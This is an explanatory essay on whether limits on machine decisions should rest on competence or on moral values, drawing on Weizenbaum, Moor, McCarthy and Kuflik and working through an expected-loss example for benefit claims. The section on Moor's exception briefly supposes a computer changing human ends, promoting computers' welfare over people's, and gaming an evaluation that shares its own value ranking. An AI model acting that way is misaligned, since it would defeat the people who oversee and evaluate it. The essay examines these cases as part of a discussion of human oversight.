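# Should limits on machine decisions rest on competence or on moral values?

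## What do competence-based and values-based limits on machine decisions mean?

Computer systems now recommend or make many decisions that people used to make by themselves. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, names welfare, employment and bail among the areas in which government bodies rely on machine learning, software that derives its rules from data. Many people want to keep at least some decisions away from such systems, for two kinds of reason. Some think that the machine decides badly, or that nobody has shown it to decide well. Others think that a person should make the decision however well the machine would make it. The two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same demand.

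*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) pairs cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing, and the two cases help to distinguish competence-based limits from values-based ones. Suppose a program reads a patient's scan and reports a malignant tumour. Her obvious worry is that the program is wrong. If the hospital can show her that the program misses fewer cancers than the radiologists do and raises fewer false alarms, she has little left to worry about, at least as far as the diagnosis goes. Now suppose a program sentences a burglar to two years in prison. He too may think the program got it wrong, because two years is too long or because people from his neighbourhood get harsher sentences than others. But he may also think that another human being should have had to consider his case before locking him up. He could consistently hold that objection even if he were shown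 that the program's sentences are fairer than those of the best judge in the country.

Questions of competence and of values can arise in both medicine and the courts. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, asks when algorithms perform well enough to replace people in sentencing, a question about competence that a patient could also ask about a medical system. The law professor Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies the same standard to diagnosticians and judges, arguing that we should use a machine if its output is good enough, whatever goes on inside it. People also raise both kinds of objection to AI in many kinds of jobs. Among the survey answers in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), one participant would reject a medical advice system that often misdiagnosed patients, while another objected to an AI use simply because "human interaction is better".

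Suppose a legislature bans machines from sentencing defendants, and both camps vote for the ban. Ten years later, a new program produces better sentences than judges do by every known measure. The members who voted for the ban because the old programs were unreliable no longer have a reason to keep it. They now have a reason to repeal it, because defendants are getting worse sentences than they need to. The members who voted for it because they thought only a person should send someone to prison still have that reason to keep it.

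### The two kinds of argument

A *competence-based argument* is an argument that a machine should not make a decision because it would decide worse than the available alternative, or because nobody has shown that it decides well enough. For example, a hospital may refuse an excellent program if nobody has tested it on patients like its own. The relevant alternative is what a particular patient would actually get, so a program that is worse than a cancer specialist may still be better than an overworked generalist or a six-month wait.

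*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, contains a clear example of a competence-based limit. People who work with a decision tool can become complacent and rely on it too much. The paper concludes that, special circumstances aside, nobody should use such tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human" at the task. This limit is strict, but it stops applying once a tool meets that standard.

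A *values-based argument* against letting a machine make a decision rests on moral reasons that would still apply if the machine decided as well as any person. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) makes such an argument about decisions that affect a person's life or liberty. It claims that in some of these cases a decision by a non-human would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed that it was right, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. On this view, bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining what a program does are real problems, but solving them would not remove the moral objection.

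The labels could mislead, because competence also matters for moral reasons. A missed tumour can kill someone, and a hospital that tolerates avoidable misses does wrong. "Values-based" refers only to moral reasons that do not depend on how well the machine performs. A values-based argument need not be absolute. Someone may think that a defendant loses something when a machine sentences him, but that a large enough gain in fairness would be worth the loss.

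People often disagree about which family an argument belongs to. In the legal literature, Cox (2026) calls the two camps "humanists" and "machinists". Humanists defend a right to a human decision. Machinists answer with what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument, which holds that most of the principles humanists cite support only a right to a *better* decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Machinists are therefore trying to show that arguments that look values-based are actually competence-based.

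### Stipulated competence

We can tell whether an objection to machine decisions is based on competence or values by assuming that the machine decides at least as well as the best human, and that everyone knows it. This assumption is called *stipulated competence*. An objection that no longer holds under it is competence-based, while one that still holds is at least partly values-based.

If the program decided as well as the best judge, the burglar could not complain that it repeats prejudices learned from past sentencing decisions. He could still complain that nobody has to answer for sending him to prison. A complaint that nobody can tell him why he got two years is harder to classify. The best judges give reasons, so a program that matched them would have to give reasons too, but perhaps he wants to hear them from somebody who believes them.

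The bar is deliberately much higher than anyone needs to set in practice. Volokh, for instance, would accept a program that does as well as the average member of the group it would replace. Assuming more removes every doubt about performance, so any remaining objection must be about something else.

The test does very little beyond sorting objections. An objection that disappears when we assume the machine is competent may still be decisive today, because the assumption doesn't show that existing machines are competent or that future ones will be. A hospital can justify rejecting an unreliable program without a theory of dignity. But competence-based reasons are not permanent. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports Huq's conclusion that human decisions will be more accurate and less biased than those of AI tools only on a limited and contingent basis, at best.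 Where human decisions do have that advantage, it is a good reason to prefer a person.

Passing the test doesn't show that an argument for a limit is good, either. For example, the argument that machines should not sentence people because it would hurt wig makers' business passes easily.

A more serious complication is that the result depends on what "deciding well" includes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge is conceptually undesirable, not just beyond the present state of computer science. Even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would do so through correlations, for example among patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection seems to apply even to a machine that decides well, since its rulings are assumed to be correct. But one could also say that a judge who reaches rulings this way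 is judging badly, whatever the rulings are, so the machine was never deciding well. To keep the test usable, this section uses "deciding well" to cover the decision and the reasons given with it, but not how the decision-maker reached it or who or what the decision-maker is. On this definition, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument only just counts as values-based.

People often do not know what a good decision would be. Even judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do, which Cox discusses as normative uncertainty. If nobody can say what the best judge would decide, it is not very clear what it means to assume that a machine does as well.

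### What it is for a machine to make a decision

"The machine decides" can mean only that it selects an option, as a coin toss does. It can also mean that the machine gathers relevant considerations, uses them to compare possible courses of action, and selects one on that basis. A program that flags every scan with a spot above a certain size is closer to the first sense. One that takes in the patient's history, ranks several possible diagnoses and recommends the most likely is closer to the second. Both count as machine decisions here, and neither requires the machine to be conscious.

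Although people wrote the program, no person decided the burglar's case, because the programmers had never heard of him. Earlier human decisions do bear on who is responsible for the result. Kuflik, in *Computers in control*, a philosophical paper from 1999, describes computer decisions as subordinate, meaning that they put into effect earlier human decisions about which factors count and how to handle them.

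Being able to make a decision is also different from having the authority to make it. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew this distinction for computers, as one between ability and power. The distinction is familiar from human institutions. As *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes, the law sharply limits what government agencies may do even on matters where they are more expert than Congress and the courts. Competence-based arguments give a reason to withhold power from a machine only until it has the ability, whereas values-based arguments are directly about whether it should have the power.

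It is not always clear whether a person or a machine holds the power to decide. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in a judgment. Birss said that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing. He still made the decision, although ChatGPT supplied a paragraph. The official record would look the same if he had signed a ruling that he could not assess. Kuflik adds that when people have no other source of expert advice, a computer can gain authority without anybody deciding to grant it.

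### The forms a limit can take

People who agree that machines should not simply decide may want quite different rules. Applied to sentencing, the main ones are these:

- A ban. No machine passes sentence on anyone, including a defendant who would prefer it.
- An opt-out. The machine passes sentence unless the defendant asks for a judge instead.
- A right of appeal. The machine passes sentence, and a defendant who objects to the result can take it to a person with authority to change it.
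- A required human sign-off. The machine proposes a sentence, which has no effect until a judge approves it.
- A temporary moratorium. This works like a ban, but it ends on a set date or when the machine meets some condition.

The phrase "right to a human decision" can refer to several of these. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right in some form, typically as review by a person who makes the final decision. When Huq wrote in 2020, no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

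"A human can step in" can mean more than one arrangement. Kuflik distinguishes unlimited freedom to override the machine from freedom to override it only in well-defined emergencies. A pilot should perhaps not overrule a reliable autopilot because he thinks he can save 5 per cent on fuel, but he certainly should if the plane is heading for the side of a mountain. People who give up overriding individual decisions can still review the system's record periodically and withdraw its authority.

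A rule alone does not show whether it rests on competence or on values. A moratorium sometimes reflects doubts about competence and a ban sometimes reflects values, but a person with values-based objections may settle for a moratorium because it is all she can get, and a person who doubts that anyone could ever test a sentencing program properly may want a permanent ban on competence grounds. A right of appeal might exist to catch errors, to make sure that somebody has to face the defendant, or for both reasons.

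### Kuflik's two complaints

Well before machine learning came into wide use, Kuflik was writing about autopilots, radiation machines and "expert systems", which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He divided objections to computer control into two kinds: people cannot make these devices reliable enough, and some tasks should not be handed to anyone or anything else.

The evidence for unreliability came mostly from software engineers. One of them had analysed a module of just 100 lines and found 38 million possible paths through it, including 500,000 that valid data could follow, so testing could cover only a small part of what the program might do. Small errors can also have enormous effects. A single wrong character in the specification of a control program sent the rocket carrying the Mariner I spacecraft off course. In the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy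 machine, an operator corrected a mistyped command and the machine gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose. Kuflik concluded that "for the time being" computer control belonged mainly in uses where safety was not at stake. Where safety was at stake and continuous human control would be even less reliable, he thought people might still need a way to override the computer. This limit is competence-based because it depends on how reliable computers are, and Kuflik presented it as temporary.

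For the other complaint he set reliability aside. He imagined a system called Gift-Perfect, which stores information about the people you love. You only have to type "birthday gift for Mom", and it works out what she would most like, orders it and pays from your account. The present is assumed to be a good one, yet Kuflik thinks the system misses much of the point of giving, because a gift should reflect some involvement by the giver. Effort alone is not enough, and he mentions a man who goes to great lengths to find a present that he would like himself. In a lighter example, a computer solves the daily crossword faster and more accurately than you can. Nobody would want it to, since the point of a crossword is to solve it yourself. Both examples use stipulated competence, though Kuflik does not call it that.

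These examples differ from court decisions, however, in who bears the loss. Someone who hands over a crossword loses by it themselves. A judge who hands over sentencing may only be relieved of a heavy caseload, and if anyone has a complaint, it is the defendant. An argument about living one's own life therefore needs further support before it applies to decisions about other people.

Values can also be a reason to let a machine decide. Kuflik thinks a computer may be the more humane choice when the work is tedious and mistakes would do no serious harm, even if it is less reliable than the people it replaces.

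Kuflik argues that people must keep the ability to review a computer's performance and revoke its role, even when the computer is more reliable than people overall. This demand, his best known, doesn't fit neatly under either complaint. It rests partly on competence, because a machine with an excellent average can still fail grossly on occasion. It also rests on a view about what responsible people may give up, which isn't specific to machines. Kuflik would say the same about a patient and a distinguished doctor.

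## What did Weizenbaum and Moor argue about decisions computers should never make?

The dispute that Kuflik joined in 1999 was already more than twenty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers prove able to do them. The philosopher Moor wrote his 1979 paper partly in reply. He accepted that computers might one day justifiably make a very wide range of decisions, and permanently ruled out only one kind.

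### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum came to the subject through a program he wrote. In 1966 he created the first chatbot, which played a psychotherapist, according to The Guardian's *'A certain danger lurks there'* (2023). A user typed a complaint on an electric typewriter, and the program replied with a question or a word of sympathy. According to Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum was profoundly disturbed that other people read too much into this simple program.

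In a passage Moor quotes from the book, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, some of which may be correct. He objects that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, rejected that reading. He pointed to a sentence in the book saying that he can see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien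 to ours over a certain range of human affairs.

Buchanan, also a computer scientist at Stanford, summarized the book as an informal argument. The first premise is that it is wrong to make anyone treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathy with the people who have them.

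The conclusion follows only if deciding about someone without fully understanding them means treating them as less than a whole person. That premise condemns human judges too, since no judge fully understands the burglar in front of her. Buchanan adds that people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, as when they vote. Weizenbaum partly answered this objection when he discussed surgeons. He said a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh, but should still, somewhere within himself, perceive the patient as a whole person. One might add that a computer does not perceive patients this way.

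Only parts of Weizenbaum's case hold if we assume that computers decide competently. One part is that computers are outsiders to human life, like visitors from another culture whose reasons for deciding are bound to be inappropriate to the setting. If his worry is that outsiders get things wrong, assuming competence removes it. If he means that an outsider should not decide even when it gets things right, the worry remains, but being an outsider no longer explains much, and he has to say what else is wrong with letting computers decide.

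The contrast in the book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, runs into similar trouble. In a passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum says computers can "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than people. A correct verdict reached by calculation would then be like a coin toss that happened to come up right. The objection may be that calculation misses things a wise judge would notice, in which case it wouldn't apply to a machine that missed nothing. Or it may be that a verdict must come from judgment to be acceptable, whatever its content and reasons. This second objection still holds if we stipulate that the machine is competent, though only barely, like Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection to AI judges. It leaves open why a defendant should care how the court arrived at a correct and well-reasoned verdict.

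Weizenbaum's appeal to care is stronger. He wanted researchers to renounce projects that substitute a computer for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", a phrase that Buchanan quotes. A program could make the same recommendations as a devoted therapist and still not care what happens to the patient. The argument applies better to psychiatrists than to judges, because a defendant may well expect respect from a judge but can hardly expect love.

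However, Weizenbaum appealed to the effects of computer psychotherapy when he explained why he would oppose it even if it "cured" people. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of what it means to be human that would do too much harm to the culture. He remarked that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms both the patient and the surgeon. These are moral worries, but whether computer therapy would have such effects is a factual question.

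### McCarthy's hostile review

In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) mainly charged that Weizenbaum's book uses computing to illustrate a larger thesis, that it is immoral to see the world as science does. He traced this thesis to Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Theodore Roszak. He also complained that Weizenbaum makes extreme statements and later contradicts them, and that his apparent hostility to analysing living things into parts would rule out medicine if taken literally. Weizenbaum answered that he was not against science, but that any system of thought gives an impoverished view of life when people take it to be the only legitimate one.

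McCarthy and Weizenbaum's exchange about therapy bears more directly on machine decisions. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) said that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He proposed to debate whether it could be immoral to try to write a psychiatric program, assuming it went through the customary medical tests for efficacy and side effects. On this approach, much of Weizenbaum's objection becomes an objection about competence, because a program whose patients end up seeing themselves as objects is a bad therapist. Weizenbaum partly agreed, since he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in the full sense. But he also feared for the wider culture, which includes people who never use the program, and a clinical trial would not detect harm to them.

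McCarthy did not want computer therapists in 1976 either. He knew of no program he would support, and he thought it premature to work on one until researchers understood mental processes better. He and Weizenbaum therefore agreed at the time that computers should not be used as therapists, but progress in psychology would remove only McCarthy's objection.

McCarthy also denied that a computer's different experience must make it alien. He pointed out that deafblind people develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This is good evidence that a mind can do without some of the usual senses, but weaker evidence about computers, because deafblind people have human bodies and childhoods. Present-day language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them far more information about human life than the programs of 1976 had. But if language leaves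 out part of human experience, as the book's argument requires, then training on text leaves it out too.

McCarthy's complaint about Weizenbaum's word "obscenity" is harder to dismiss. He asked for a definition, and wanted to know how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing one. Weizenbaum had written that the obligation not to treat life as an object might not even need explaining, and he urged readers to refuse when an inner voice told them an act was wrong. Buchanan objected that scientists owe the public reasons for stopping a line of research as much as for continuing it, and that knowing somebody has consulted their conscience doesn't necessarily make us safer. A ban on machine judges needs reasons too, since a defendant who gets a worse sentence because of the ban could reasonably ask what it is for.

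### Moor's reply

Moor set aside any computer that might count as a person and asked how well the rest could make decisions. He held that how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match human beings. Results in mathematical logic do not settle the question in advance. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, but people can't do that either.

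Moor used this position against both enthusiasts and sceptics. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future", but Moor saw no strong evidence for this. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor responded by citing DENDRAL, a program that was expert at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules from laboratory data. But DENDRAL did not confirm Simon and Newell's prediction, because in most of chemistry it did no better than a novice at choosing hypotheses.

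Moor thought Weizenbaum confused lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider who lacks relevant facts can learn them. A doctor visiting a remote community may make better medical decisions than any of its members. Similarly, a computer never has a bacterial infection, but it may be very good at making decisions about infections.

Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a decision. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a computer could give, Moor argued, he had not shown that they must always be unacceptable. Moor could imagine a computer supporting its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, and where standards are fuzzy, as in court, such justifications are important evidence of competence. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, Moor replied that we often judge people competent by their performance alone, knowing little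 about what goes on inside them. Whether a computer works as we do also depends on how we describe it. A checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel looks a few moves ahead, as human players do, but unlike them it scores each position with a weighted sum of features of the board.

Moor's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that computers are bound to judge badly, but Weizenbaum had already conceded that they might judge correctly. Moor also allows that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the *power* to make some decisions. A French lawyer might know English law better than most English judges, yet nobody in England would have to obey her rulings. Weizenbaum can therefore still say that computers should not have a judge's power, though he would need to argue for it.

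### Three dubious maxims

Moor then supposed that computers had become competent at many kinds of important decisions, and asked whether people should still forbid them to make any decisions. He tested three possible rules, which he called "dubious maxims".

Moor considered the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. We enjoy deciding things for ourselves, and a computer that told us which shoe to put on first in the morning would make life worse, however competent its advice. But people might also want to keep making medical decisions that a computer could make far better. If the computer would save many lives and prevent much suffering, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide.

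Another proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are certain kinds of factory work and prolonged space travel, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be morally better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to put people through them. Kuflik later said much the same about tedious jobs.

The rule Moor found most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He challenged it by imagining computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers cause, but whose accident rate soars whenever passengers override them. The case for preventing overrides would then be persuasive.

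Each rule contains the word "never", so a single counterexample refutes it, but Moor thought that all three still point to something important. The examples also show that neither competence nor other values always take priority. A large gain in competence can outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves, but sparing people miserable work can outweigh a gain in competence.

The medical example is less decisive than it looks, because Moor does not say who wants to decide. If doctors want to keep diagnosing because they enjoy it, that cannot outweigh their patients' lives. If a patient wants to decide about her own treatment, many people would say she may turn down the better option, and the number of lives computers save elsewhere doesn't change that. The driving example is also limited, because it gives a reason to stop passengers from grabbing the wheel but no reason to stop a legislature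 from taking the cars off the road if their record gets worse. Kuflik thought people must keep that kind of control.

### The instrumental view and its exception

Moor concluded that people should regard computer decision-making instrumentally, asking in each situation whether using a computer would promote their values and goals better than leaving the decision to a person. To answer, they need evidence about the computer's competence and the consequences of relying on it. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program might still find that its doctors had stopped examining patients.

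Weizenbaum's fear for the culture fits quite easily into Moor's scheme, as a possible consequence to investigate. The idea that some ways of treating people are wrong however much good they do fits less easily, because Moor asks which arrangement better promotes our values. Someone who thinks that a defendant has a claim to a human judge wants this defendant to have one, even if a machine would produce better results overall. She is not asking the courts to maximise the number of defendants who get one.

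Moor's one permanent exception is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or how they rank against one another. His examples are promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth and understanding. We judge all other decisions by such values, and by definition we have nothing more basic by which to judge the values themselves. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we want to prohibit them from changing those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

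It makes sense for this limit to be permanent when the others are not. On the instrumental view, people should lift any other limit once they have evidence that a computer would serve their values better. That evidence would be worthless if the computer could rewrite the values. For example, a system that had decided to rank obedience above truth would do very well on a test that used the same ranking. Stipulating that the computer is competent doesn't help much either, because if there is no further standard for judging answers about ultimate values, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to answer as well as the best human.

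This is in tension with Moor's reply to Weizenbaum, in which he allowed that a computer might produce a superb theory of justice. Any theory of justice is in large part about which values come first. People also argue about basic values constantly, and some of their arguments are better than others. Moor could reply, using his distinction between ability and power, that a computer may be able to propose a ranking of values, perhaps an excellent one, but only people should have the power to adopt it. The exception would then limit computers' authority on the basis of values, even if they had something useful to contribute.

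### Dehumanisation and responsibility

Moor thought that the exception would rule out very little, because people rarely decide to change their basic values. He was more worried that computers would dehumanise our lives. Weizenbaum shared this worry, but Moor explained the danger differently. He thought that computers need not be incompetent or evil to pose it, and that they might one day run much of society better than people do. But the computers he was discussing are not persons. They cause things to happen without being legally or morally responsible for them, and nobody can sue one. People therefore have a continuing responsibility to ask what a computer is competent to do, how its competence has been demonstrated, and why it should make this particular decision. Economic incentives and other pressures can discourage them from asking.

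In one of Moor's examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff. The computer only worked out which 20 per cent of the employees have the least seniority. Someone else decided to lay people off, and the announcement conceals this. Weizenbaum had noticed the same evasion. According to Buchanan, he complained that managers and doctors do not feel responsible for the decisions of programs that nobody understands.

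Better computers would not fix this kind of neglect, because it can occur even when the computer is perfectly competent. It can also do harm when people keep making decisions they should have handed over to a computer. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* is more pessimistic. It argues that computers can never be moral agents, and that nobody could be held responsible for an original decision made by one. Moor, by contrast, holds that people remain responsible for asking whether the computer should be deciding at all.

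### Johnson's objection

The layoff list also raises a difficulty for the exception. Sorting employees by seniority favours long service over, for example, the needs of a new employee with three children, even though it looks like clerical work. Moor wanted to keep computers from choosing human values and goals, but the computer ethicist Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can do this in the way he wanted. She suggests that the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision-making prevent it.

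Ordinary systems illustrate the problem. A search engine has to put its results in some order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the order influences what people see. A cancer-screening program needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and a lower one will catch more tumours but send more healthy people for biopsies. The cars in Moor's own example have to trade journey time against the risk of killing someone. Engineers can't avoid that trade-off, because a car that took no risks couldn't drive at all. These choices set priorities among basic values, which the exception expressly covers.

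A defender of Moor could reply that the car only applies a priority that people have chosen. Regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do with speed limits, and the software carries out their decision. That is a fair reply where someone has made the decision. But a general instruction to protect life and avoid delay does not settle how long to wait behind a cyclist, and software that learns from examples may make a trade-off that nobody wrote down or even considered. In such cases, there is little difference between applying our values and ranking them.

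The defender does better to appeal to ability and power again. Requiring computers to produce decisions free of values would be hopeless, but the exception can instead require people to keep the final say over those values, by finding out what trade-offs a system makes and changing the ones they reject. McCarthy had recommended something similar in 1976, when he said that if people put wrong assumptions into a program, critics should attack the assumptions rather than rationality. This answer preserves the exception, but people have to discover the trade-offs before they can reject them, and a search engine can shape what its users know and want for years without anyone noticing a decision about values.

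How much Moor's exception forbids depends on how strictly one reads it. If it forbids only an outright decision to replace human values with others, it permits almost everything, including a program that sentences burglars. A stricter reading also forbids a computer to settle priorities that people have left open, which would rule out many decisions in court. A two-year sentence for burglary, for example, reflects some balance between punishing the burglar, protecting his neighbours and giving him a chance to reform. When a legislature sets only a maximum sentence, the judge has to find that balance, and a program that replaced the judge would have to find it too. On the strict reading, then, Weizenbaum's conclusion about judges follows from Moor's own exception, at least until people agree on the balance and write it into the law.

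## How is it settled whether a machine decides well enough?

Moor wanted evidence of a computer's competence before anyone relied on it. A quick source of evidence would be a general list of what people and machines are each good at. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, a group of American psychologists, wrote one long before Moor's paper, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), to help decide which air-traffic jobs to give to "men" and which to machines. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to general principles, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing,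 and doing many things at once.

People still cite the list, as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* does in discussing present-day AI. But several entries are out of date. For instance, machine learning now does some of the reasoning from examples that the list credited to people. Fitts and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they described some of their own statements as little better than informed opinion. They recommended research measuring people and particular machines on the same tasks.

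Even an up-to-date list wouldn't settle whether people or machines should decide welfare claims, because the job mixes routine work with pattern recognition and judgment. To find out which does it better, one has to compare the mistakes each makes on that job.

### The expected-loss rule

The competence-based rule gives the decision to whichever decider has the lower expected loss. Expected loss is the average harm from a decider's mistakes, given how often each kind of mistake happens and how bad it is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a test of this kind for choosing between a person and an automatic system to detect failures. The test requires knowing how likely each is to miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and how much harm wrong decisions do and how much benefit right ones bring.

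For decisions to grant or refuse something, and assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the formula is:

loss = wrongful refusals × cost of a wrongful refusal + wrongful grants × cost of a wrongful grant

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 4,000 are valid. Its officials wrongly refuse 12 per cent of the valid claims and wrongly grant 8 per cent of the invalid ones. A machine would wrongly refuse 9 per cent and wrongly grant 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they give the following errors:

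| | Officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 12% of 4,000 = 480 | 9% of 4,000 = 360 |
| Invalid claims granted | 8% of 6,000 = 480 | 10% of 6,000 = 600 |
| All errors | 960 | 960 |

The officials and the machine make the same number of errors, 960. To choose between them, the agency has to say how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful grant. If a wrongful grant counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as *r*, the officials' loss is 480*r* + 480 and the machine's is 360*r* + 600. The machine is better only when *r* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant. At *r* = 3, for example, the officials' loss is 1,920 and the machine's is 1,680, while at *r* = ½ the losses are 720 and 780.

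A family that the agency wrongly refuses may lose its home, while a wrongful payment costs the public money that the agency may be able to recover. Many people would therefore put *r* well above 1. Someone who thinks that wrongful payments will destroy public support for the benefit might put it below 1. People who choose different values of *r* could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the machine is competent enough to replace the officials.

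Their arguments still rest on competence, since both would change their minds if the error rates changed enough. But a test can't establish competence until somebody has made a value judgment about errors. Moor's exception gives a reason for people to make that judgment themselves.

The totals also leave out who suffers from the mistakes. If most of the machine's 360 wrongful refusals fall on disabled people whose paperwork looks unusual, its loss is the same as if they fell on claimants at random. The agency could give those refusals more weight, but doing so would be another value judgment.

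### Decisions that nobody can mark

The formula assumes that someone can tell which decisions were wrong. Moor uses betting on horses as an example of a decision under clear standards. The horse either wins or doesn't, and a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain how. Under fuzzy standards, many decisions are hard to mark as correct or incorrect. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor gives, but colleagues can check the reasons for individual grades.

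Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could show which ones had led to a recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the experts disagreed among themselves about some treatments. If they would have accepted only 70 per cent of one another's recommendations, MYCIN was doing well. A fair test would mix the program's recommendations with doctors' and hide which were which.

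Human graders are not a reliable standard either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of computing work shared a marking guide but showed almost no agreement. Individual graders were also inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. A machine that agreed perfectly with one of these graders would disagree with most of the others, so agreement with a person can't be the measure of its competence.

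Checking justifications helps, but a fluent writer can give good reasons for a bad decision. American courts have a similar problem when they review expert agencies on subjects that judges do not understand well. According to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, they can still check that an agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. One could test a program in a similar way. If its stated reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant's savings are too high, the agency using it can lower the savings figure, change nothing else, and see whether the program still refuses the claim.

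### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions have a right answer that no one ever learns. A judge who jails a defendant before trial can't find out whether he would have committed another crime if released. The defendants she released are a poor guide to the ones she jailed, since she released them partly because they seemed safer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

When a judge demands cash bail, no one can observe how the person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial way round this problem. They studied Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and demanding cash bail. In a randomly selected set of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation computed from the person's age and criminal history. Because the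 cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges who see the recommendation release 50 more such people per thousand cases than judges who don't, they must be demanding needless bail from 50 fewer. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many needless demands either group of judges makes in total.

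The program's performance without a judge is harder to measure, because it never decided a case alone. Sometimes the judge demanded bail when the program would have released the person on a signature. Nobody knows what that person would have done if released that way, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for the difference in performance between judge and program.

Even these comparisons depend on a debatable definition of a correct decision. The researchers count a release on signature as a mistake if the person later misses court or commits a crime. But some people would do so whether or not they had to pay bail, and it isn't obvious that demanding bail from them is correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that accounting for it requires stronger assumptions.

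The benefits agency can test its decisions more easily than a court can. It can pick some refusals at random and investigate them thoroughly, which is expensive but harms no one. A court that released random defendants to see who reoffended would risk other people's safety.

### From the test to the job

A program may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked at six models' answers to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 in law and in ethics. The paper treats this as evidence that part of the original scores came from familiarity with the wording. An agency that tested a program on published past claims could overestimate the program's accuracy for the same reason.

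The mix of cases can also change after the test. Suppose the agency sets *r* at 2 and adopts the machine because the machine's loss is 1,320 and the officials' would be 1,440. The next year, a false rumour about who qualifies leads many ineligible people to apply, and only 2,000 of the 10,000 claims are valid. If every error rate stays the same, the machine's loss is now 1,160 and the officials' would be 1,120. The officials are now the better choice, even though the machine judges each kind of claim as well as it did before.

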